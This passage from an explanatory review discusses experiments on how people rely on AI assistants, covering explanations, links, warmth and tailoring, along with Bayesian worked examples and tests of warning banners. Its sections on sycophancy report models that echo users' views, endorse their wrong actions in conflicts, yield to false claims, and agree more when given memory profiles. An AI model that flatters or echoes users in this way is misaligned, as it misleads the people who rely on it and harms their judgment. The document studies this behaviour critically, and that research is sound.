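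To find out whether trust causes reliance, researchers have to change people's trust and see whether their reliance changes too. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which a message about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI. The message did not significantly reduce how much specific AI-generated misinformation influenced their reasoning. Labeling a debating chatbot "Chinese" likewise lowered one kind of trust without noticeably reducing how much it persuaded people.

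### When people learn how it works

In August 2025, the researchers behind the three videos ran a second experiment to measure reliance. They showed the same videos, or none, to 604 people who used language models at most about twice a week. Each participant then answered eight obscure factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The task came from an earlier experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One self-contradictory answer said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and then that the government has banned diving there.

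The videos barely affected reliance. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 75.8% of the time after no video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 76.6% after the companion video (*p* = 0.49). Each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from learning the mechanism, but a large benefit is unlikely.

The exception was answers that contradicted themselves. Participants as a whole accepted 62% of these, while those who had watched the machine video accepted 57%. But the video's viewers also accepted slightly more of the consistent answers, 87% against 85%, so their overall reliance did not fall. Noticing contradictions did not help anyone score better, because Theta contradicted itself as often in right answers as in wrong ones. If real assistants contradict themselves mainly when they are wrong, the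 viewers' extra alertness would be more useful outside the experiment.

In this experiment, people who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models, such as knowing and reasoning, relied on Theta more (*p* = 0.01), but each extra point on the seven-point scale went with only about 18% higher odds of agreement. The companion video in the first experiment had raised these ratings by about half a point. Even if the relationship is fully causal, a change of that size would shift agreement by less than two percentage points, so talking people out of these beliefs would probably reduce reliance very little.

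In a smaller experiment, learning how an AI writing assistant works may have led people to accept more of its mistakes. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools to write a cover letter under time pressure. Half watched a video on how to use a writing assistant, and half watched one that also explained how it works. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the assistant's suggestions. People who had seen the explanation understood the system better and found it easier to use, but they tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions, and their letters contained more grammatical errors.

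Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system made people overconfident in it, but the sample is too small to be sure. In a pilot with eight people, the difference went the other way. Errors appeared in 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who knew how the system worked, and in 22% of those accepted by the others. The researchers based the main experiment's sample size on that large difference, so it could reliably detect only a large effect. Spelling is also an odd test of this knowledge, because language models rarely misspell words and someone who understands them has, if anything, less reason to check the spelling.

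Presentation had far larger effects in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study of health workers. In clear-cut cases, the workers followed 84.7% of a chatbot's correct answers and 58.7% of its incorrect ones. When the chatbot appeared as a friend, they followed 90% of its incorrect advice. When it appeared as the health department, they followed only 9.1% of its incorrect advice but still 90.5% of its correct advice. The size of the health department effect is very uncertain, because the standard error is compatible with a reduction in the odds of anywhere from about a quarter to nearly 100%. The framings are good evidence that presentation can matter. They are weak evidence about the belief that chatbots look up answers, because they also changed who seemed to be giving the advice and none of them explained how a chatbot produces it.

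### When the answer itself changes

The original Theta experiment varied the answers people saw but did not try to change their beliefs. Kim and colleagues began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. The participants paid attention to explanations, contradictions and links to sources. In August 2024, the researchers tested these features on 308 Americans. Each person answered eight questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had got right, and saw one answer from Theta to each. Theta was right half the time, and its answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

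| What came with Theta's answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Both also made people more confident and less inclined to ask a follow-up question. Without explanations or links, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions whose wrong answers sound plausible.

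All the links were real and relevant, which is not always true of an actual assistant's links, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked still got most questions wrong. They answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but did not click. Clicking nearly doubled the time people spent on a question, from 1.1 to 2.1 minutes. The researchers did not assign who would click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

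Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included both the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and population figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance and on only three questions, so differences between the questions may account for part of this gap. The effect was larger in the later experiment with the videos, which varied contradictions deliberately.

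A chatbot's tone can also affect whether people accept its wrong answers. Yazan and colleagues gave about half their participants a "warm" chatbot, whose answers had the same content but opened with "Amazing question!" and included emojis. These participants had about twice the odds of accepting a wrong answer (*p* = 0.03). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth matters specifically when the chatbot is wrong, but the estimated effect on right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.057). A simpler reading is that warmth makes people more willing to accept any answer. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when they explained how they had decided.

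### Whether beliefs about the mechanism matter at all

These results suggest another explanation, that people rely on an assistant because it writes well, checking takes effort, little is at stake, and it was right the last time. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) attributes trust in chatbots to biases such as the halo effect, in which one good quality, such as fluency, makes people assume others. It also names authority bias, the tendency to believe a system that seems knowledgeable. The health workers are a counterexample to authority bias, since they became more discerning when the chatbot appeared as the health department.

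The rival account does not require users to be foolish. A sensible person checks an answer when

error rate × chance that checking finds the error × cost of acting on it > cost of checking.

Suppose a tenant thinks that one answer in twenty is wrong and that a check would find half of the errors. If a wrong answer would cost $40, checking is worth at most 0.05 × 0.5 × $40 = $1 of effort. If it would cost $1,200 in rent, checking is worth up to $30. This calculation doesn't depend on how the assistant works, so a tenant who thinks it looks up answers in a database should make the same decision about checking as one who knows it predicts the next word, if both have found it right nineteen times out of twenty.

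The two Theta experiments mostly support this account. With the same kind of question, the videos changed overall agreement by about two percentage points, while a contradiction in the answer lowered it by 23. Past success also seems to matter. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people trusted chatbots more if they used them more often, and one participant who used ChatGPT throughout the day said they trusted it "kind of blindly".

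But the formula leaves out where the user's estimate of the error rate comes from. An assistant's error rate varies with the question. Without a search, it is far more likely to be right about the date of a famous battle than about last month's change to a city's rent rules. Someone who knows that it is composing from old training text can anticipate this difference, while someone who imagines a database may expect both answers to be equally good. Correctly understanding how the assistant works would then help people decide which answers to check, without lowering their overall trust. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that fits this, in which descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task.

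Beliefs may also affect how people interpret an answer. Nine of the 16 participants in Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study took ChatGPT's explanations as more or less faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. One said that a citation implies the information came from that source. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea that the explanations were faithful. If explanations persuade people partly because they seem to describe how the answer was reached, then a mistaken belief contributes to an effect that seems to come from fluency alone.

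The experiments were also weak tests of whether correcting a belief helps. A video of less than five minutes is little compared with months or years of experience. The questions were trivia with little at stake, and Theta provided no links in the video experiment. A viewer who had just learned that Theta composes its answers could still do little but guess, and on questions this hard a guess was probably worse than Theta's answer. Accepting the answer was therefore reasonable even for someone who fully understood the video.

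None of these experiments recruited people who believed that AI assistants look up their answers, changed that belief, confirmed the change, and then followed them through weeks of ordinary use. For a single factual question, the rival account has better evidence. Correcting the belief might reduce reliance on wrong answers more over a longer period, or when people can check the answers, but these studies are too short to tell.

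### The cost of doubting a good assistant

People can also reject answers that are right, which researchers call under-reliance, so reducing reliance does not always help. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, some participants judged a question too hard for the chatbot and discounted its answer. This helped when the answer was wrong, but when it was right, each standard deviation increase in perceived difficulty cut the odds of accepting it by nearly four-fifths. Overall, these judgments slightly lowered accuracy. One participant wrote that chatbots "were mostly wrong", although half the answers had been right.

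Under-reliance may also contribute when people using an assistant do worse than the assistant does alone. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 members of the public and ten medical scenarios. Language models working alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their usual resources. As with the physicians given GPT-4, people's doubts about the models may be only part of the reason they did worse than the models alone.

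The cost of doubt depends on how often the assistant is right. In the first Theta experiment, links without an explanation were best at protecting people from wrong answers: participants still got 31.8% of those questions right, compared with 23.1% when they had both an explanation and links. But when Theta was right, links alone gave 73.4% accuracy and the combination 79.9%. If *p* is the share of answers that are right, the two designs lead to equal accuracy when

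73.4*p* + 31.8(1 − *p*) = 79.9*p* + 23.1(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* ≈ 0.57. Below that, people do better with links alone, and above it they do better with both. For an assistant that is right 95% of the time, the design that best reduces over-reliance would lower users' accuracy from about 77% to 71%. These rates come from hard questions and a system that was wrong half the time. People would probably learn to accept more from a better one, so the true break-even point could be different.

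## Tailored answers and users who do not know they are tailored

In the Theta experiments, everyone who saw a wrong answer saw the same one. An assistant can also give a wrong answer because of who is asking. Users who think the assistant would tell anyone the same thing have no reason to discount such an answer, and may take it as confirmation when it only repeats their own opinion.

### Wording, examples and conclusions

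An assistant can tailor the wording of an answer, for example by explaining interest rates more simply to a child. It can tailor the examples, such as by using drug doses to explain interest rates to a nurse. It can also tailor the conclusion, so that two people who ask the same question get different verdicts or recommendations.

Tailoring the conclusion is right when the fact about the user is relevant to the question, as a tenant's city is to a question about rent law. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that knows someone is a vegetarian and suggests only vegetarian recipes. An assistant that changes a factual verdict to suit the user's political party is being sycophantic. A useful test is whether a well-informed adviser who wasn't trying to please the user would also change the answer after learning the fact.

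Tailored examples are harder to judge, because an example can illustrate a claim or serve as evidence for it. Comparing a flood barrier to a hospital ward may help a nurse understand the barrier. But if a tenant who blames greedy landlords asks why rents are rising, and the assistant gives three true stories about greedy landlords, it has answered the question through its choice of examples.

Researchers differ in what they count as sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists four versions: agreeing with false statements, endorsing what users did in personal conflicts, supporting their political views, and failing to question how they framed a request for advice. Rates from different kinds of study can't be compared. Some measures also count reasonable agreement as sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From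 Preference Data to Personalization*, avoid this by classifying the user's claim, for example as valid, refuted, contested or a matter of values, before judging the reply. Under their scheme, strongly challenging a valid claim counts as a fault, but agreeing with it does not.

### What an agreeing reply is worth

Suppose a user is 60% sure that a claim is true, tells the assistant so, and the assistant agrees. How much surer the user should become depends on how the assistant produces its replies. If it judges claims independently and is right 80% of the time, it agrees with 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

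(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.48 / 0.56 ≈ 86%.

Now suppose that half of the replies merely echo the user's lean and the other half are as good as before. The assistant agrees with a true claim 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% of the time, and with a false one 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% of the time. The user should now be

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.54 / 0.78 ≈ 69%

sure. If every reply is an echo, the assistant agrees whether the claim is true or false, and the user should stay at 60%.

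| Share of replies that echo the user | How often the assistant agrees | Right confidence if it agrees | Right confidence if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 86% | 27% |
| Half | 78% | 69% | 27% |
| All | 100% | 60% | It never disagrees |

The agreeing reply could be word for word the same in all three cases. The cases differ in what the assistant would have said if the claim had been false, which the user cannot see. Someone who mistakes the half-echoing assistant for an independent one will feel 86% sure of claims that are true only 69% of the time, and will be wrong more than twice as often as they expect. Asking again makes this worse, because a user who treats three agreeing replies as independent opinions would go from 60% to 99% sure, even if all three were echoes.

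Disagreement is still fully informative, because an echo never contradicts the user. A reply that disagrees must come from the independent half, so the user's confidence should drop to 27% in either case. People who decide the assistant is a flatterer and ignore everything it tells them will miss these replies. They can also stay at 60% when an independent assistant has given them good reason to be 86% sure.

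Users can in principle get an independent opinion by hiding which way they lean, but an earlier message or a saved memory may already have revealed it.

### Evidence chosen to fit a guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyse a similar problem in which the chatbot provides evidence instead of a verdict. A user has a guess, *h\**, about how something works and asks for more examples. A sycophantic chatbot draws them from what the guess predicts, *p*(*d* | *h\**), where *d* is an example, instead of from the world as it is, as an unbiased chatbot would. The user doesn't know this and updates on the examples as if they were unbiased, so each one makes the guess look better.

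Although individual users grow more certain, users as a group get no closer to the truth. Suppose 100 people each think theory A is 60% likely and theory B 40% likely, and 60 of them propose A to the chatbot while 40 propose B. After enough examples, the 60 are certain of A and the 40 are certain of B, so the average belief in A is still 60%. The result holds in general because the probability of seeing example *d*, averaged over the guesses people might make, is Σ *p*(*d* | *h\**) *p*(*h\**), which is also the denominator in Bayes' rule. The two cancel, so the average belief in any theory is the same as before the conversation.

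In this model, the user's only mistake is to assume that the chatbot's examples come from the world. A perfectly rational person, neither biased nor vain, can be misled this way. If the same person knew that the examples came from their own guess, they would not update at all, since they would have seen the same examples whether the guess was true or false.

To test the prediction, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a version of a 1960 puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Everyone saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. People tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then showed them two more sequences that obeyed the rule. After each one, they gave their current guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct.

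| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A chatbot with no instructions about which sequences to choose had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. When another version was instructed to make people feel intelligent and correct, 11.8% of them found the rule.

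The results for confidence are firmer than those for discovery, because the difference in discovery between sequences that fitted the guess and sequences that contradicted it could be due to chance. About 70% of people given random sequences still failed to find the rule, so the main benefit was that they stopped being sure of a wrong one. More people given random sequences also left before giving a final rating (16.1%, against 1.8% of those whose sequences fitted their guess), but this could hardly explain a gap of more than 60 points.

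Every sequence the chatbot was supposed to show was a true example of the rule, so it could mislead people without making a false statement. The puzzle is abstract and nobody had a stake in the answer, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a question about someone's health or marriage. Batista and Griffiths varied only how the chatbot behaved, and did not measure whether people thought it had chosen the sequences to fit their guesses.

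### What makes models agree more

If an assistant knows nothing about a user, it can echo only what the user has just typed. Saved memory and long conversations give it more to echo. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. The students made an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

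With nothing else in the context, the share of sycophantic replies ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Adding a memory profile, a summary of what the student's chats had revealed, raised the rate by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1's rate did not change significantly with either the profile or the full conversation. Llama 4 Scout's rate did not change significantly with the profile but rose by 25 points with the full conversation. That last figure is less reliable because the model produced gibberish with 38% of the students' conversations, which the researchers had to exclude.

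These increases don't necessarily mean the models were adapting to each student. Long, unrelated text with no information about any user also raised the rate, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference. The memory profile also came with an instruction to personalise, and Jain and colleagues suggest this instruction may matter more than the information in the profile.

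The results were different for politics. The students compared explanations of policy written with and without their conversation in the context, and rated how close each was to their own views. Including the conversation made no significant difference on average. But the more accurately a model had inferred a student's politics, the closer its explanation came to the student's views, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale when the inference was very accurate. The prompt asked for one policy that the government could adopt, so a model could match a student's politics by picking a different policy, without misstating any facts. Students rated the two explanations differently about half the time, though some of those differences must be due to chance, since two replies without any context would also differ.

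Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement. The messages came from invented users, each with a profile. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before that user's message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, while a different user's profile changed little. This is better evidence than the student study that models respond to the match between the person and the question. The rate rose for all 14 models, by anywhere from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

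The effect was smaller when a long conversation came between the profile and the message. With about 32,000 tokens of unrelated maths and science in between, inappropriate agreement was 2.42 points above the rate with no added context. Without the profile, the maths and science lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points, but unrelated text raised sycophancy in three of the models Jain and colleagues tested. The two studies used different models and different filler, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

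The user's manner mattered more than the profile. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it.

Memory also seems to make models worse at rejecting plain errors. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) gave models false statements related to a user's interests and scored their resistance from 0 to 100. GPT-4o-mini scored 81 without memory and between 38 and 44 with four memory systems. The models also tended to confirm "memories" that were not in the memory store. The memory systems fetched personal details even for unrelated questions, and the models gave more attention to those details than to the question.

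Training may encourage agreement too, though less than people often suppose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a small preference for agreeable answers in the human comparisons used for training, which are a common explanation for sycophancy. In three collections of these comparisons, people favoured the more agreeable answer by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Automated marking may also contribute. An AI judge's marking scheme for "social harmony" rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user was wrong. A small model trained on schemes like this one agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when it was trained on schemes that rewarded the opposite values.

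None of these tests used a product's own memory feature, and newer models have replaced many of those tested. The messages were also designed to elicit echoes, so the rates do not estimate how often everyday replies are echoes. The tests do show that the echoing share in the worked example depends on the model and on what is in its context, neither of which most users think about.

### What users notice

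*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports the best-known experiments on sycophancy and users. The researchers first tested 11 models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

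In two experiments with 1,605 Americans in total, participants imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. Another 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got the sycophantic version felt more in the right, by 2.07 and 1.55 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined conflicts and by 1.03 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship, by 1.34 and 1.04 points in the imagined conflicts and by 0.49 points in the real ones.

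These figures compare the effects of two kinds of slanted advice. The researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. The second may have left people feeling guiltier than they would have felt with no chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from flattery. The real conflicts also had no outside verdict on who was at fault, and the sycophantic chatbot must sometimes have been right. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* uses a better baseline, because it compares an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one that presents several perspectives.

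People did not seem to recognise the flattery when a sycophantic chatbot told them they were right. In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants described the chatbot in their own words, and they called the sycophantic one "objective", "fair" and free from bias about as often as the non-sycophantic one. They also rated the sycophantic chatbot's replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

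Some participants read advice written in a warm, chatty style and others read a plain version. Some believed that a person had written it and others that an AI had. Neither difference significantly changed the advice's effect on how far people felt in the right or how willing they were to make amends. Knowing that the adviser is an AI is evidently not enough for people to notice that it is taking their side.

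Users may rate an assistant lower for resisting them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, three instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and one given no instructions. In the first test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers to factual questions. The objective version still gave the right answer 81.9% of the time, the version without instructions 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

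Then 200 people each used one version of the assistant to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Another 198 each used one version to get feedback on emails they had written. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the one without instructions. They did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the one without instructions, perhaps because that one was already agreeable enough.

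The version people used had no significant effect on how often they changed their opinions or on the quality of their final emails. People who talked to the objective version were more likely to become less confident in their opinions than people who talked to the version without instructions. Becoming less confident is a reasonable response to an assistant that doesn't simply agree, and it may be part of what they disliked.

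Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed fairly large effects on opinions or writing. Participants also had little chance to benefit from the objective version's accuracy, because the question about the four-day week has no correct answer and nobody in the email task was arguing for a false fact. A person who had lost money by trusting a flattering answer might have rated the two assistants differently.

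### Where tailoring did little

An assistant that knows more about a person is not necessarily more persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people about their work, studies and hobbies, then told them about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts. They then talked to an assistant running GPT-5.4 that argued against the experts, and decided again.

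The assistant used the same arguments with everyone. For some people it explained them using terms and analogies from their own background, for some it added praise and emojis, and for some it did both. The rest got a plain version with neither, which lowered confidence in the experts most. The version with both additions was more persuasive than the versions with only one.

In all four groups, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, at rates that did not differ detectably between groups. An assistant with no information about the people it talked to could therefore turn most of them against the experts' advice. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly relied on the assistant more but did not trust it more.

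This experiment tested tailored examples and wording, but not tailored conclusions. The assistant did not know what each person had decided and argued against the experts' view to everyone, so it could not adjust its position to suit anyone. It also announced the tailoring with a line such as "Let me explain it based on your background in" followed by the person's field. That may have put people off, or an analogy with cookery, for example, may be a poor way to explain a flood barrier. We can learn little from either possibility about an assistant that changes its conclusion without saying so.

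Earlier research on personalised persuasion is mixed. Yazan and colleagues describe one study in which a personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents, and another, with 77,000 participants, in which personalisation was ineffective. Akbulut and colleagues report a small effect in what appears to be the same large study. Either way, personalisation had a modest effect compared with the choice of model and training.

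Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a longer trial, in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. For one group, the chatbot kept summaries of earlier conversations. For another, it had a profile of the user based on a long questionnaire, and for a control group it started afresh each day. Over the five days, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful. Neither form of personalisation significantly changed how fast these ratings rose. Each day had its own topic and the trial had no group without a chatbot, so some of the rise could have come from the topics.

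On the last day, the researchers tested how much participants relied on an AI assistant. Participants listed unusual uses for a paperclip and could copy any of the assistant's 20 suggestions, ten plausible and ten supposedly impossible. They expected a bonus for plausible uses. The researchers defined over-reliance as the number of impossible suggestions a person copied.

| Compared with the control group | Extra impossible suggestions accepted | Extra plausible suggestions accepted |
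|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with memory | 0.12 (standard error 0.20, not significant) | 0.48 (standard error 0.22, *p* = 0.027) |
| Chatbot with questionnaire profile | 0.17 (standard error 0.20, not significant) | 0.28 (standard error 0.22, *p* = 0.196) |

Personalisation therefore had no detectable effect on over-reliance, and given the standard errors, an increase of much more than half a suggestion out of ten is unlikely. The result for plausible suggestions with memory was exploratory and not corrected for multiple comparisons, so it may be due to chance. Even if the effect is real, accepting more good suggestions is not a fault.

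All participants saw the same suggestions, whatever the chatbot knew about them. The test therefore measured whether five days of personalised advice made people more credulous in general, rather than whether they would accept a wrong answer that suited them, which was the worry that motivated it. The scoring is also debatable, since one of the "impossible" uses for a paperclip was as a compass needle, and a magnetised steel paperclip works quite well as one.

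After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than those in the control group (*d* = −0.35 with memory and −0.41 with the profile). The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may feel intrusive. That can't explain the memory result, because on the first day there was nothing to remember. The instructions to personalise may have changed how the chatbot wrote. Willingness to take advice then rose in all groups, and fastest in the profile group.

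One result suggests that memory changed people's behaviour without their noticing. By the researchers' automated count, the number of personal details in people's messages grew faster with the memory chatbot than with the control (*p* = 0.011), yet the two groups described their conversations as equally intimate. This analysis was exploratory too, but if it holds up, an assistant that remembers people also gets more personal information to tailor its answers with.

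### What users believed about the tailoring

Most of this research varies what the assistant does but does not establish what users think it is doing. Naveed and Fain collected ratings of respect, trust and satisfaction, which don't measure whether users thought the assistant would have agreed with the opposite view. Yazan and colleagues told everyone who received tailored answers about the tailoring, so they could not compare people who knew about it with people who did not.

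Akbulut and colleagues measured whether people noticed the personalisation. They didn't tell participants which group they were in, but those with personalised chatbots rated the replies as considerably more personalised than the control group did (*d* = 0.67 with memory and 0.79 with the profile). People can evidently tell when an assistant knows things about them. However, the researchers asked participants whether the replies felt personal and whether the assistant seemed to know them well. Someone could answer yes to both and still assume that anyone would get the same advice.

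Cheng and colleagues came closest to testing the belief itself. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, they asked people how objective the adviser was. The gap between the effects of the sycophantic reply and the other reply was wider among people who thought the adviser more objective, both in how right they felt and in how willing they were to make amends. We would expect this from the worked example, because people should give a verdict more weight when they think its source is reliable. That should also hold when the verdict goes against them, so part of the wider gap may come from people who were told they were wrong and took it seriously.

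But the researchers did not manipulate how objective people thought the adviser was, and people may have called it objective because they liked its verdict. A proper test would truthfully tell half the participants that the assistant tends to side with whoever is asking, then give everyone the same flattering reply.

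## Whether notices on the screen correct the belief or the behaviour

A company could put a line of text above the chat telling every user that its assistant tends to side with whoever is asking. Such notices cost almost nothing, and ChatGPT and Gemini already carry a general one saying that AI can make mistakes. Several studies have tested the effects of these notices.

### Five steps from notice to action

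For a notice to change what someone does, the person has to see it, understand it, believe it, apply it to themselves and act on it. Suppose a tenant gets a confident answer about a rent limit, with "AI can make mistakes" in small print below. The tenant has to read the small print and realise that a mistake could be a precise, fluently stated number that is wrong. They have to believe that this happens often enough to matter, and that it could happen to them, not only to people who ask careless questions. Then they have to act, for example by checking the limit on the city's website.

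Even if most people get past each step, few may reach the end. If 80% of those who reach each of the five steps get past it (an invented figure), about 33% (0.8⁵) will act on the notice. Most studies measure one or two of these steps, so the same notice could look like a success in one study and a failure in another.

### Labels that people believed

A label saying that an AI wrote something is the simplest notice, and people generally believe it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but some were labelled as the work of an expert AI model, some as the work of a human policy expert, and some had no label. Of the participants told that the author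 was an AI, 94.6% believed it.

The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the AI label made almost no difference. Support rose 0.11 points more with the label than without it (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label could have removed at most about a fifth of the persuasion. The comparison with the human label allows for a larger effect, with an interval from −2.89 to 0.80. But a law requiring AI labels would mostly add them to messages that had no label, so the comparison with no label is more useful.

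The label may have had little effect because it gave people no reason to think the message was wrong, and even described the AI as an expert. Some people also learned nothing new from it, since 31% of those who saw no label already thought an AI was the author. The participants answered in July 2024, and opinions of AI may have changed since.

Earlier research had more mixed results, partly because it often measured something other than changes in opinion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human. In another, people who were told that an AI had written some advice rated its source as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. People can call an argument unpersuasive and still be persuaded by it, so ratings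 of persuasiveness are a poor substitute for measuring opinions before and after.

### A banner that warns of flattery

A warning that an assistant flatters its users gives them a reason to discount what it tells them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested such a warning on 2,610 people. Each had been in a dispute similar to one of four the researchers described, such as leaving someone out or making someone uncomfortable, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, with instructions to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified.

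The four groups differed only in the banner that stayed above the chat throughout. One group had no banner. Another saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third was told that the chatbot was AI and also read, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth saw the same warning, plus a sentence saying that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

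Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, how right they had been, and how willing they were to apologise, make things better or change something about themselves. The table gives each banner's effect compared with no banner, in standard deviations (*d*), with 95% confidence intervals for the last two outcomes.

| Outcome | "AI, not human" | Sycophancy warning | Warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
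| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No detectable effect | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No detectable effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | No detectable effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No detectable effect | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

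Telling people that the chatbot was AI had no measurable effect, presumably because they already knew. Both sycophancy warnings made people think slightly less of the chatbot, but neither reliably made them feel less in the right or more willing to make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but not its influence on them, which is a stronger conclusion than the data support. The warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and the feeling of being in the right by 0.08 or 0.09. These effects are nearly equal, but only the effect on objectivity was statistically significant. The contrast with objectivity is clearer for willingness to repair the relationship, on which the stronger warning had almost no effect.

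Before seeing the data, the researchers also set a stricter test, under which they would conclude that a banner had no meaningful benefit only if the confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. Of the six results for feeling in the right and willingness to repair, only two clearly pass: the effects of the plain AI banner and the stronger warning on willingness to repair. The plain banner's effect on feeling in the right is borderline, and the other three results are inconclusive.

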